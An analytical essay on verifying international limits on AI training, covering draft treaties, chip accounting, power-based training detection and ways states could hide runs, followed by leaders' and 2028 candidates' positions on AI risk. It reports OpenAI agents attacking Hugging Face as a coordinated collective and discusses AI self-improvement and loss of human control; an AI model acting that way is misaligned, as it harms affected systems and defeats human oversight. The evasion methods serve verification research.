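Even a precise limit is of little use to a government that cannot tell whether its rivals are keeping it. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States asked for seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that summer did not cover underground tests. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each government had chosen its number by deciding how much uncertainty it would accept, knowing that inspections could also be used for spying.

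Limits on AI training would lead to the same kind of bargaining. Governments have not started bargaining, but researchers have drafted treaties and are testing some of the tools that inspectors would need.

### Draft treaties

The most detailed draft comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Their agreement of November 2025 would forbid training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. Smaller runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power in one place than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips from 2022), which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move the hardware to a monitored site.

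MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposes that an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, enforce the treaty. The Council would decide unanimously and oversee a technical body that tracks chips and inspects sites. It could respond to a breach with extra monitoring, confiscation of chips or a call for sanctions. As a last resort, member states could use hacking or military force to attack a site where someone was building superintelligence.

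The Council also approves short-notice inspections. If approval must be unanimous, as the summary implies, either country could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. MIRI answers that the United States and China would also keep watching each other with their own intelligence services. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gave more of the work to a central agency, with auditors inside high-risk organisations. The two rivals are more likely to accept the newer arrangement, but it leaves smaller members with little means of checking anything themselves.

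Other drafts set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify a figure. Two of those four, Anthony Aguirre's and *A Narrow Path*, require a licence for training runs from 10²⁵ FLOP and forbid only those above 10²⁷, a thousand times MIRI's limit. Aguirre's proposal relies on cryptographic proof of what a developer trained and on kill switches in the chips, with no on-site inspectors.

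Daley considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would have to declare large training runs in advance but could make them as large as they liked. A jointly run secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access if they did not match. The two countries would agree beforehand on the consequences of a serious breach. This arrangement would give each side warning of what the other was building, but would not prevent either from building something dangerous.

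### Declaring and counting the chips

All of these proposals depend on some combination of four checks.

| Check | Main methods | What it can reveal | State of the methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare chips and data centres | National declarations, factory and sales records | Chips that an owner leaves out | Workable for new chips, with large gaps for old ones |
| Confirm the count | Inspectors, chip identifiers, power readings | Missing or extra chips at a declared site | Workable now |
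| Confirm what the chips are doing | Power meters, network taps, partial reruns, interviews | Forbidden training at a declared site | Interviews possible now, devices need research |
| Search for hidden sites | Satellites, electricity records, whistleblowers, spies | Undeclared sites | Fairly reliable above 10 megawatts, poor below |

New chips are easier to declare than existing ones, because so few factories make them. According to Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located the buildings for only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A treaty would start with those chips missing, and location checks built into new chips would do little to help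 find them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors at a declared site can read each chip's identifier and count the chips. They can also compare the site's power use with what its chips should need, but this is a rough check. An H100 and its share of the server have a power rating of about 1.28 kilowatts and typically use 80 per cent of it, so a hall with 10,000 H100s would draw 10.2 megawatts before cooling. If the operator claimed to be running them at full power, inspectors would expect 12.8 megawatts, and the operator could run another 2,500 chips without exceeding that figure.

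### Checking what the chips are doing

The same chips can train a new model or run a finished one (inference), and inspectors have to tell which is happening without learning trade secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this: security features inside the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and espionage. The last three need little new technology, though nobody knows how well whistleblowing would work in a country that punishes informers. A country could probably evade the technical methods until researchers have done much more work on them.

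Power meters are among the more promising verification tools. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference does not produce this rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a method for detecting it with a meter that the operator does not control. The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The most effective disguise, varying the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings. Over a whole day, the method still detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs, and in small experiments the disguise made training take 93 to 267 per cent more compute. The power data were simulated, so the method still needs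 testing in a real data centre, where other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

A sensor on the chip's own power supply measures more detail. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes one that compares the current with recordings of the work the operator has declared, so inspectors don't have to foresee every method of cheating. However, they must trust the recordings, which an operator could corrupt by secretly training a model while inspectors make them.

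Inspectors can also repeat part of a training run. The developer regularly saves the state of the model and the data it used, and inspectors rerun some randomly chosen intervals on a computer that both sides trust. If 5 per cent of the recorded intervals are false, checking 60 of them has about a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) classes this approach as needing few resources but statistical, unlike a cryptographic proof. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) offers a version for customers who pay a company to adapt a model and want to know that it did so honestly. A state has more to gain from forging records than such a company does. Rerunning intervals also cannot detect a training run that nobody recorded.

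*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a network tap on every link between a data centre and the outside world, which would keep a short digital fingerprint of the traffic. The tap would make it harder to get a secretly trained model out of the building unnoticed, though it could not directly prevent the training.

Daley warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Tools that reveal more about compliance from the same data can also reveal more about how a rival builds its best model, which gives the rival more reason to refuse access. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws on the history of nuclear verification to argue for doing the technical work now, even if the political opportunity seems unlikely. Panda also proposes an exchange between experts. Joint tests on an unimportant data centre would be a low-risk way to start.

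### A secret training run on small sites

A rich company in the United States that broke a treaty by training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP over two years would need about 2,100 H100s. In one building, these would draw about 3.4 megawatts with cooling, too little for satellites to identify the site reliably. But a building that suddenly used that much electricity around the clock would attract the power company's attention. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that fewer than a thousand American sites use enough electricity to hide the extra load. Inspectors could visit most of those sites.

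The company could instead split the chips among about 130 sites with 16 H100s each. Every site would train its own copy of the model and periodically exchange updates with the others over the internet. The chips and servers at each site would draw about 16 kilowatts, or 26 with cooling, which is as much as 20 American households use. A site with its own electricity meter would stand out, because few businesses use that much power day and night. British Columbia's power company has detected loads of about this size by comparing readings from different parts of its network. Cannabis growers were stealing electricity at up to 4,000 sites, using 20 to 40 kilowatts at each, and the utility cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

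A careful company would therefore put each group of chips behind the meter of a business that uses at least five times as much electricity. Parshall counts about 235,000 possible hosts in the United States. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of *k* hidden sites among them, inspectors who choose at random and never miss anything need to visit:

Inspections = 235,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/*k*))

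For 130 sites, this comes to about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year. The American workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so a search of this size is feasible. Each site also needs a host, electricians and occasional repair workers, any of whom could reveal it.

The same formula gives a much less encouraging result for MIRI's own limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A run just over that limit needs only two such sites for two years, and finding one of them would take about 91,000 inspections a year. A violator would gain little at present, since anyone can download a stronger model, but violations become harder to detect as the limit falls. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that, as limits fall, the search for hidden sites fails before the other checks do.

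The number of sites a large run needs is still very uncertain. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that 10²⁶ FLOP would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion of hardware, and would produce a model no better than one trained in one place with about a fifth of the compute. Parshall used a modified version of Rahman's simulator and assumed internet connections ten times as fast, which helps explain why their estimates differ. Both estimates go far beyond existing evidence, since the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 200 times less than 10²⁶. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a more basic objection from Mueller, that AI compute is ordinary distributed computing and governing it would require unrealistic control over all such computing. That objection will grow stronger if small sites become efficient.

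Parshall's method assumes that inspectors can trust the electricity meters, but a cheating Chinese or American government could order a utility to falsify its records or build its own power plant. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could hide as many as 100,000 H100s under the sea, though only under demanding conditions, and that a data center in a mine would be much easier to maintain. The best protection against a cheating state is to account for chips before they disappear, supplemented by information from spies and defectors.

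### The comparison with nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) notes that António Guterres backed the idea of a similar body for AI in 2023. MIRI borrows several provisions from nuclear agreements.

The comparison with nuclear weapons works best for materials. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, a frontier model needs advanced chips, and both are difficult to make. But the amount of uranium a bomb needs is roughly fixed by physics, and the IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its benchmark. Better algorithms, by contrast, can reduce the computing power needed to train a model. A finished model can also be copied on to a hard drive, whereas a country that wants a second bomb must produce more material.

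Large data centres are far easier to spot than uranium enrichment plants, because a centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year can run on roughly 100 kilowatts, about as much as four of the 16-chip sites. But uranium leaves particles that inspectors can wipe off a surface and identify years later, while chips carry no such trace of the models they have trained. If inspectors arrive after a secret training run has finished and the operator has deleted the files, they may find only chips that should not be there.

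The comparison with nuclear inspections is weakest for civilian use. Power reactors mostly use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, and inspectors can measure whether a sample is far above that. An AI data centre can switch from answering customers' queries to training a forbidden model without changing its chips. Shutting one down over a false alarm would also harm the businesses and hospitals that use it.

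Breakout is the time a country needs to go from open defiance to the forbidden capability. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of material ready for use in a bomb within about a month. Now suppose a government expels inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of their top speed for 8-bit numbers, the chips perform 7.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second:

Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP: 10²⁴ ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 12,700 seconds, or 3.5 hours

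Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP: about 15 days

Neither figure is the time to superintelligence, which might take many larger runs. But other countries could hardly agree on sanctions before the first big run was over. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that dismantling the chips and their supply chain could lengthen breakout to a decade or more. They chose to let people keep the chips so that existing models could still be used.

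The IAEA's record also shows the limits of inspection without enforcement. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. That treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. MIRI's draft would require 12 months and oblige the departing state to give up the means of building superintelligence before leaving. A state that wanted to leave in order to build superintelligence would probably refuse.

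### Threatening sabotage

Whether a treaty deters cheating depends on the penalty as well as the inspections. Parshall borrows a simple rule from the literature on arms control. A rational government cheats only if:

Probability of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

A 50 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating if the gain is as large as the penalty, but deterrence takes a 90 per cent chance if the gain is nine times the penalty. A government that expected superintelligence to bring permanent dominance would therefore cheat despite very good inspections, unless it feared something much worse than sanctions.

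Some strategists would rely on that fear without a treaty. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, described what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each great power watches the others' AI projects and threatens to disable any that might give its owner decisive superiority, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres. They argued that states could already do this, and that the threat would discourage anyone from trying to win the race outright. Governments would not have to sign anything or admit inspectors, which is an advantage when they distrust each other.

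The threat of sabotage still requires much of the knowledge that a treaty would provide. A country that cannot find 130 small sites cannot sabotage them either. It also has to decide when to strike, which is difficult because an AI project improves gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is a visible event. Spies may not know whether the next training run will produce a superintelligence or a slightly better model. If they overestimate the danger, their government could start a war unnecessarily.

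The damage from attacking a data centre may not last, since developers can keep copies of a model elsewhere. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. Force can also leave the attacker knowing less, as when Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. An attack on a data centre in China or the United States would be an attack on a nuclear power, so a threat to carry one out would be either hard to believe or very dangerous.

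Sabotage is more credible against a small country outside an agreement. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud services could deter and detect AI development by non-members. Its draft also requires an attacker to limit the damage, explain its reasons publicly and stop when the dangerous work stops. Those conditions would make an attack easier to interpret, but the country under attack might respond before it hears the explanation.

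### What better algorithms do to a fixed limit

Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year, so any fixed limit in FLOP becomes less strict over time. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match today's runs of 10²⁶ after about 4.2 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 3). Rahman assumes a treaty would slow the yearly gain in efficiency from 200 per cent to 50 per cent, which would extend that time to about 11 years. METR's finding that AI is now speeding up AI development suggests the 2024 estimate may understate the current rate of improvement.

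The limit on unmonitored hardware would weaken too. If compute requirements fall to a third every year, then after four years a fifth of an H100 could do what 16 H100s do now. According to MIRI, an H100 has only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so inspectors would eventually have to monitor people's homes. Scher and colleagues consider this morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute requirements by a factor of 7.2.

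MIRI's draft allows the technical body to lower the limits, and in an emergency the body's head could do so for up to 30 days without the Council's approval. But lower limits are harder to verify, as the search for two hidden sites shows. The draft therefore also forbids research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Inspectors would enforce this ban mainly through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. This approach assumes that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

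That assumption is becoming outdated because AI agents already do part of this research. They run as inference, which the draft largely permits, and a power meter set up to detect the pattern of power use in training would miss a thousand agents searching for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once AI can substantially automate its own development, a treaty would also have to control inference, using more invasive measures. Inspectors would then need to know what the agents are working on, which is the information that companies and governments most want to keep secret.

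## How national leaders have treated the threat

A treaty that covered AI research would need the support of a few heads of government, and they disagree about whether there is a danger to control. President Donald Trump calls the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, while Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, thinks AI is near a dangerous tipping point. The table compares six leaders' views of the danger, what they want done about it and what they have done.

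| Leader | Is the danger real? | What should be done? | What has the leader done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Donald Trump**, United States | A "HOAX" (14 September 2026) | Stay ahead of China and let companies police themselves | Signed the accord with six companies, agreed on an incident channel with China |
| **Andy Burnham**, Britain | Yes, a "dangerous tipping point" (30 November 2026) | Agree internationally that humans keep control | Set up a cabinet committee, funded testing and cyber defence |
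| **Xi Jinping**, China | Yes, alongside great opportunities (April 2025) | Keep AI under human control and coordinate on safety (September and November 2026) | Kept checks before launch, founded an AI organisation in Shanghai |
| **Ursula von der Leyen**, European Commission | Yes, up to extinction (September 2023) | Set guardrails in law | Brought the AI Act into force, then proposed delaying parts of it |
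| **Emmanuel Macron**, France | Worries more that Europe will fall behind (December 2023) | Invest more and simplify the rules | Attracted €109 billion in investment pledges |
| **Narendra Modi**, India | Thinks humans will stay in charge of their future (February 2025) | Spread access and share standards | Hosted a summit, chose voluntary guidelines |

### Amodei's warning and Trump's answer

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that even slowing AI substantially was untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on. On 12 September he called for a slowdown, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face as a "fanatically devoted collective".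 He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thought that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first asked for one. The models of that time could barely deceive or hack, so studying them to learn how to control stronger ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believed that researchers could put an extra year or two to good use. He proposed three steps:

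1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. They would need government help, since some agreements of this kind are legally difficult for competitors.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

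Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed with him. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

Reporters asked Trump about the idea the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Fortune, *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue*, 2026). On Monday 14 September, in a series of posts on his Truth Social network, he called AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax, as he did climate change and the investigation into his 2016 campaign's links with Russia. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*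 (Edelson, 2026) quotes his claim that the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers" over the companies. That day he also telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him (Stan, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, 2026).

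President Xi then came to Washington, and on 25 September the two governments agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The next day Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He also said of China, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), a copy of an Al Jazeera story. On 29 September he and six companies, including Amodei's, signed the White House accord on internal controls and outside audits.

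### A change of view or of method?

The accord is some evidence that Trump had changed his mind. It includes requests for companies to guard against biological and chemical threats and to stop their models from hacking, which would be pointless if the danger were imaginary. Trump had also sounded worried earlier, in February 2024, when he told Fox Business that AI was maybe the most dangerous thing out there, though he was thinking largely of fake videos.

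Trump's statements before and after he signed are further evidence that he changed only his method. Three days before signing, he compared AI fears to other "hoaxes". On the day he signed, he promised not to "stifle" the technology and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", as Basu reports. Three days later, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). At a meeting of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he again opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

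Trump moved part of the way toward Amodei's three steps, accepting some checks on the companies but no slowdown. The accord's outside auditor resembles the embedded evaluator in the first step, although the accord does not promise auditors an employee's access. The accord sets no limit on the pace of development, so it lacks the second step. The channel with China is a small part of the third step, but Trump had agreed to it before the accord. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei welcomed the channel and the accord and asked for a law with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

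His statements are also more consistent than they look, because a president can believe that careless companies need watching without believing that AI will take over the world. He denies that a takeover will happen, but says that his administration already stops AI companies from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. It had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models and asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. The Hugging Face breach weakens his position because it involved both carelessness and a loss of control.

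Politics probably explains the timing, since the midterm elections were five weeks away and candidates of both parties were distancing themselves from data centres. A voluntary accord let Trump respond to the summer's break-ins without asking Congress for a law. His motives may also have been personal. Basu (2026) writes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump regards the AI boom as his own and the safety campaign as an attempt to deny him his place in history.

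### Where words and acts diverge

Trump has acted more cautiously than he has spoken, while Burnham, who took office in July 2026, has done the opposite. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI could soon improve itself in ways people cannot fully understand or be sure of controlling. He had just received the AI Security Institute's warning letter, and had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that weekend. According to the Prime Minister's Office, his government's budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement gave no separate figure for testing.

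The cyber security bill that Burnham promised to pass would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would bring data centres under the rules. A hospital would therefore have to report an attack by an AI agent, but the agent's developer would still have no such duty in Britain. The bill may not cover government departments, and Burnham has promised only to review whether to include them, although he suspected that AI tools had enabled a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he thinks waiting for the G20 summit in November 2027 would be too slow. However, his proposed Manchester Compact depends on the G20.

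Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. In Washington on 25 September 2026 he called for AI to remain "under human control" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). In Shenzhen he urged China and the United States to coordinate on safety. Chinese officials can already stop a public launch, a power that Burnham lacks, but they use it mainly to control what models say. Xi's government is also pushing hard for adoption. A State Council plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 90 per cent penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2030. Xi's sincerity would be easier to judge if China used the new channel to report an accident at one of its own laboratories.

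The EU has the strongest legal powers over frontier models of any democratic government. In her annual address on 13 September 2023, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted a warning that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In May 2025 she said the EU now expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, instead of around 2050. But that November the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act. The proposal did not change the rules on models with systemic risk, so the delay mostly affected protections against other harms. The AI Office's small staff is a more serious sign that the EU has not matched its concern with resources.

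French President Emmanuel Macron warned in December 2023 that Europe could end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France, Germany and Italy had just proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The proposal failed, and in 2024 France voted for the finished AI Act, which placed stricter duties on frontier developers than Macron had wanted. At the Paris summit in February 2025, he announced €109 billion of planned investment in French AI and promised simpler rules.

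At the same summit, Modi said that some people worry machines will become more intelligent than humans, but that only humans hold the key to their shared future. This is more an expression of confidence than an argument, since the worry is that people could lose that key. India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, and that November it published guidelines that rely on existing law and voluntary measures. In Paris, Modi also called for common standards, but India has resisted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which its own army would have to follow.

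### The race argument

Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down is that China would benefit. In full, the argument runs:

1. The United States leads China in AI.
2. The country that builds the most powerful AI first will gain a large and lasting advantage.
3. If the United States slows down, China will not.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers that a slowdown would reduce.
5. Therefore the United States should not slow down.

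Commentators in each country often describe the other as nervous. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to a fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Trump's claim that the US leads "by a lot" is probably right about the models that American companies have not released, but less so about those on sale. The claim is hard to reconcile with his conclusion, because a country with a long lead can give up some of it to work on safety, and every month counts only when the lead is short.

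The idea that the first country wins assumes that it can control what it has built. If it cannot, coming first may only mean that it has an accident before anyone else does. Supporters of the race can reply that accidents are unlikely and a hostile China is certain, so a responsible government should worry about China. That reply is coherent, but it relies heavily on the claim that the danger is a "hoax", or something close to it.

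It also matters whether China would keep developing AI if the United States paused. On 14 September Trump wrote that Xi had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but as Stan notes, he did not say where Xi had announced this. Eleven days later, in Washington, Xi called for human control of AI, though speeches are weak evidence of what China would do. Vance was more careful in a New York Times interview in May 2025, saying he did not know whether the government would pause in a dangerous situation, because China might not pause too. The obvious way to find out is to offer a mutual slowdown that each side can check. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing down in case it becomes necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. Those tools do not exist yet, so for now a president would have to take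 China's compliance largely on trust.

The remaining disagreement is about how to weigh two risks. Slowing down is the better choice if:

Reduction in the chance of losing control × harm from losing control > increase in the chance of a Chinese lead × harm from a Chinese lead

Suppose, for illustration, that slowing down cuts the chance of losing control by 5 percentage points and raises the chance of a Chinese lead by 20. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if losing control would be more than four times as bad as a Chinese lead. Someone who thinks losing control means extinction will easily accept that. Trump thinks slowing down would cut the chance of losing control by about zero, so for him no slowdown could be worthwhile.

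Amodei accepts much of the race argument, which makes him an awkward opponent of it. In his November essay, he calls stopping the development of AI infeasible and undesirable, and insists that authoritarian states must not build it first. He would keep the export controls on chips to preserve the American lead, and use part of that lead to slow down. This answers the race argument only if the slowdown is shorter than the lead, or if China slows down too.

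### The capture argument

Vance has likened companies' requests for regulation to a "Trojan horse", a gift with an enemy inside. In Paris on 11 February 2025 he said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the incumbent. His argument has four premises:

1. Safety rules cost a small company more, relative to its size, than a large one.
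2. The companies asking for these rules are among the largest.
3. Companies lobby for what benefits them.
4. Rules that benefit large companies by excluding rivals do not protect the public.

He concludes that governments should distrust the requests.

Legislators can spare small companies the cost of rules by exempting them, as California largely did. The objection is stronger for downloadable models, because a rule that lets officials withdraw an unsafe release suits Anthropic, which can switch off access to its models, and threatens a competitor that publishes its parameters. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and his podcast co-hosts suggested in September that the panic was a coordinated "psyop" connected partly with the threat from open-source AI. They were right that there is a commercial motive, but that does not make downloadable models safe, and there is good reason to treat these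 models differently because nobody can recall them.

The claim that companies ask only for what benefits them is harder to test. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that frontier models that fail high safety standards should have their releases "blocked or reversed" by governments, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. This would apply to his own products, though a sceptic can answer that Anthropic expects to pass the tests. In August he replied to the charge of capture that Anthropic had supported policies that slow frontier companies and favour smaller rivals, but he conceded that AI tends to concentrate power, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's leaked prospectus also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but that is weak evidence of sincerity, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

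Trump's objection contradicts Vice President Vance's view that the rules are a scheme to enrich the companies. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and rules that would ruin the companies cannot also be a scheme to enrich them. Trump and Vance could both be partly right about different rules, but they would have to specify which.

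The largest gap in Vance's argument is that a warning can be true whatever the motive of the person giving it. The UN's scientific panel and Britain's institute sell no models, and they too worry about losing control. Vance's suspicion is more useful as a reason to have someone other than the companies write the rules. The White House accord does badly by that measure, because it began as Mark Zuckerberg's draft and lets each company set its own minimum standards. Yet on the day the companies signed it, Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

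### The human-control argument

Burnham's case for international rules starts from ignorance about safeguards. Its steps are roughly these:

1. AI may soon improve itself with little or no human involvement.
2. A more capable system can do more damage if it acts against people's wishes.
3. Nobody can show that present safeguards will hold for much stronger systems.
4. Governments should not let companies impose such a danger on the public without good evidence that people can control it.
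5. Therefore governments should insist that humans always keep control.

The step about self-improvement is the least certain, as the AI Security Institute said in its letter. But the argument does not depend on full automation. If people use AI to build stronger systems much faster, they still have less time to test each one.

Few people dispute that the safeguards are unproven. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, cites Amodei's admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. An optimist can reply that safeguards will improve along with the models, and that AI will help to build them. Amodei expects AI to be among the best defences against dangerous AI. He may be right, but people would then have to trust a defending system whose inner workings they understand just as poorly.

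The more serious objection is to the burden of proof. Nobody could have shown in advance that electricity would be safe, and a government that demanded such proof would have kept it off the market. Delay also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Burnham's defenders can reply, as supporters of a ban on superintelligence do, that a loss of control might be irreversible. How much proof to demand therefore depends on how bad the worst outcome could be, which is again what Trump and Burnham disagree about.

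Trump would add that existing law is enough. At the September summit he named the Justice Department as the main guardrail, according to Mills. Prosecutors can deter a person who directs a model to attack a hospital, but they are much less useful when nobody intended the attack, and they act after the damage is done.

The argument for human control also supports a stronger measure than Burnham has proposed. If nobody can show that safeguards will hold, the consistent demand is a conditional ban. A developer could accept his principle as it stands and still start training its next model immediately.

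## What presidential candidates have said and proposed

Americans will elect Trump's successor on 7 November 2028. The Constitution bars him from a third term, so both parties need a new candidate and may choose one whose view of AI differs from his. Most of the likely candidates began talking about catastrophic risk only in September 2026. In earlier campaigns, politicians who mentioned AI at all usually talked about jobs, free speech or competition with China.

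### The campaigns of 2016, 2020 and 2024

AI played almost no part in the 2016 campaign, and catastrophic harm from the technology was not an issue. But Hillary Clinton recalled in her memoir *What Happened* (2017) that visits to Silicon Valley had alarmed her about AI, and that her staff feared she would start talking about "the rise of the robots" at a town hall in Iowa.

Four years later the entrepreneur Andrew Yang centered his campaign for the Democratic nomination on automation. He argued that machines had already destroyed millions of factory jobs and would soon replace truck drivers, and he proposed paying every adult $1,000 a month. He came closest to discussing catastrophe when he called for a global ban on autonomous weapons, but this was a side issue. He left the race in February 2020, and Trump and Biden barely discussed AI that autumn.

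In 2024 the parties disagreed about Biden's executive order on AI. Trump had promised in December 2023 to cancel it on his first day, and the Republican platform called it "dangerous" and said it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The Democrats defended the order. Hardly anyone argued about the requirement that developers report their safety tests, which was the part that dealt with catastrophic risk. In her September 2024 debate with Trump, Kamala Harris briefly mentioned AI as a race the United States had to win.

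### Who is running in 2028

No major-party candidate had formally declared by 7 October 2026, according to 2028 Tracker's *2028 Presidential Candidates* (2026), which follows 42 possible contenders. Griffiths (2026), in *5 Potential 2028 Presidential Candidates Who Could Jump Into the Race*, names five people who could enter before the new year and sees no clear favourite in either party. Political Wire's *Who Wants to Run in 2028?* (2026) quotes Governor Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey, who is considering a run, as saying "everybody has a 10% chance".

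Vice President JD Vance looked like Trump's natural heir until the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections put the succession in doubt (Datoc, 2026, *Keep an eye on these six Republican candidates to launch 2028 campaigns*). A poll of Arizona Republicans listed in How I Vote's *2028 Field Updates* (2026) put Vance at 30 per cent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio at 28.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced on 8 December that she would run for the Senate in 2028 instead of for president, according to KSL's *Ocasio-Cortez announces 2028 campaign to replace Schumer, passing on presidential run*. The table includes her because she was widely expected to run for president and her supporters will be looking for another candidate. An empty cell means the person has no well-known position.

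| | Is catastrophe a real risk? | Inspection or audit | Pause or ban | Treaty | Federal or state rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **JD Vance** (R) | Distrusts the companies' warnings (Sept 2026) | Praised the voluntary accord (Sept 2026) | Unsure, because China might not pause (May 2025) | | |
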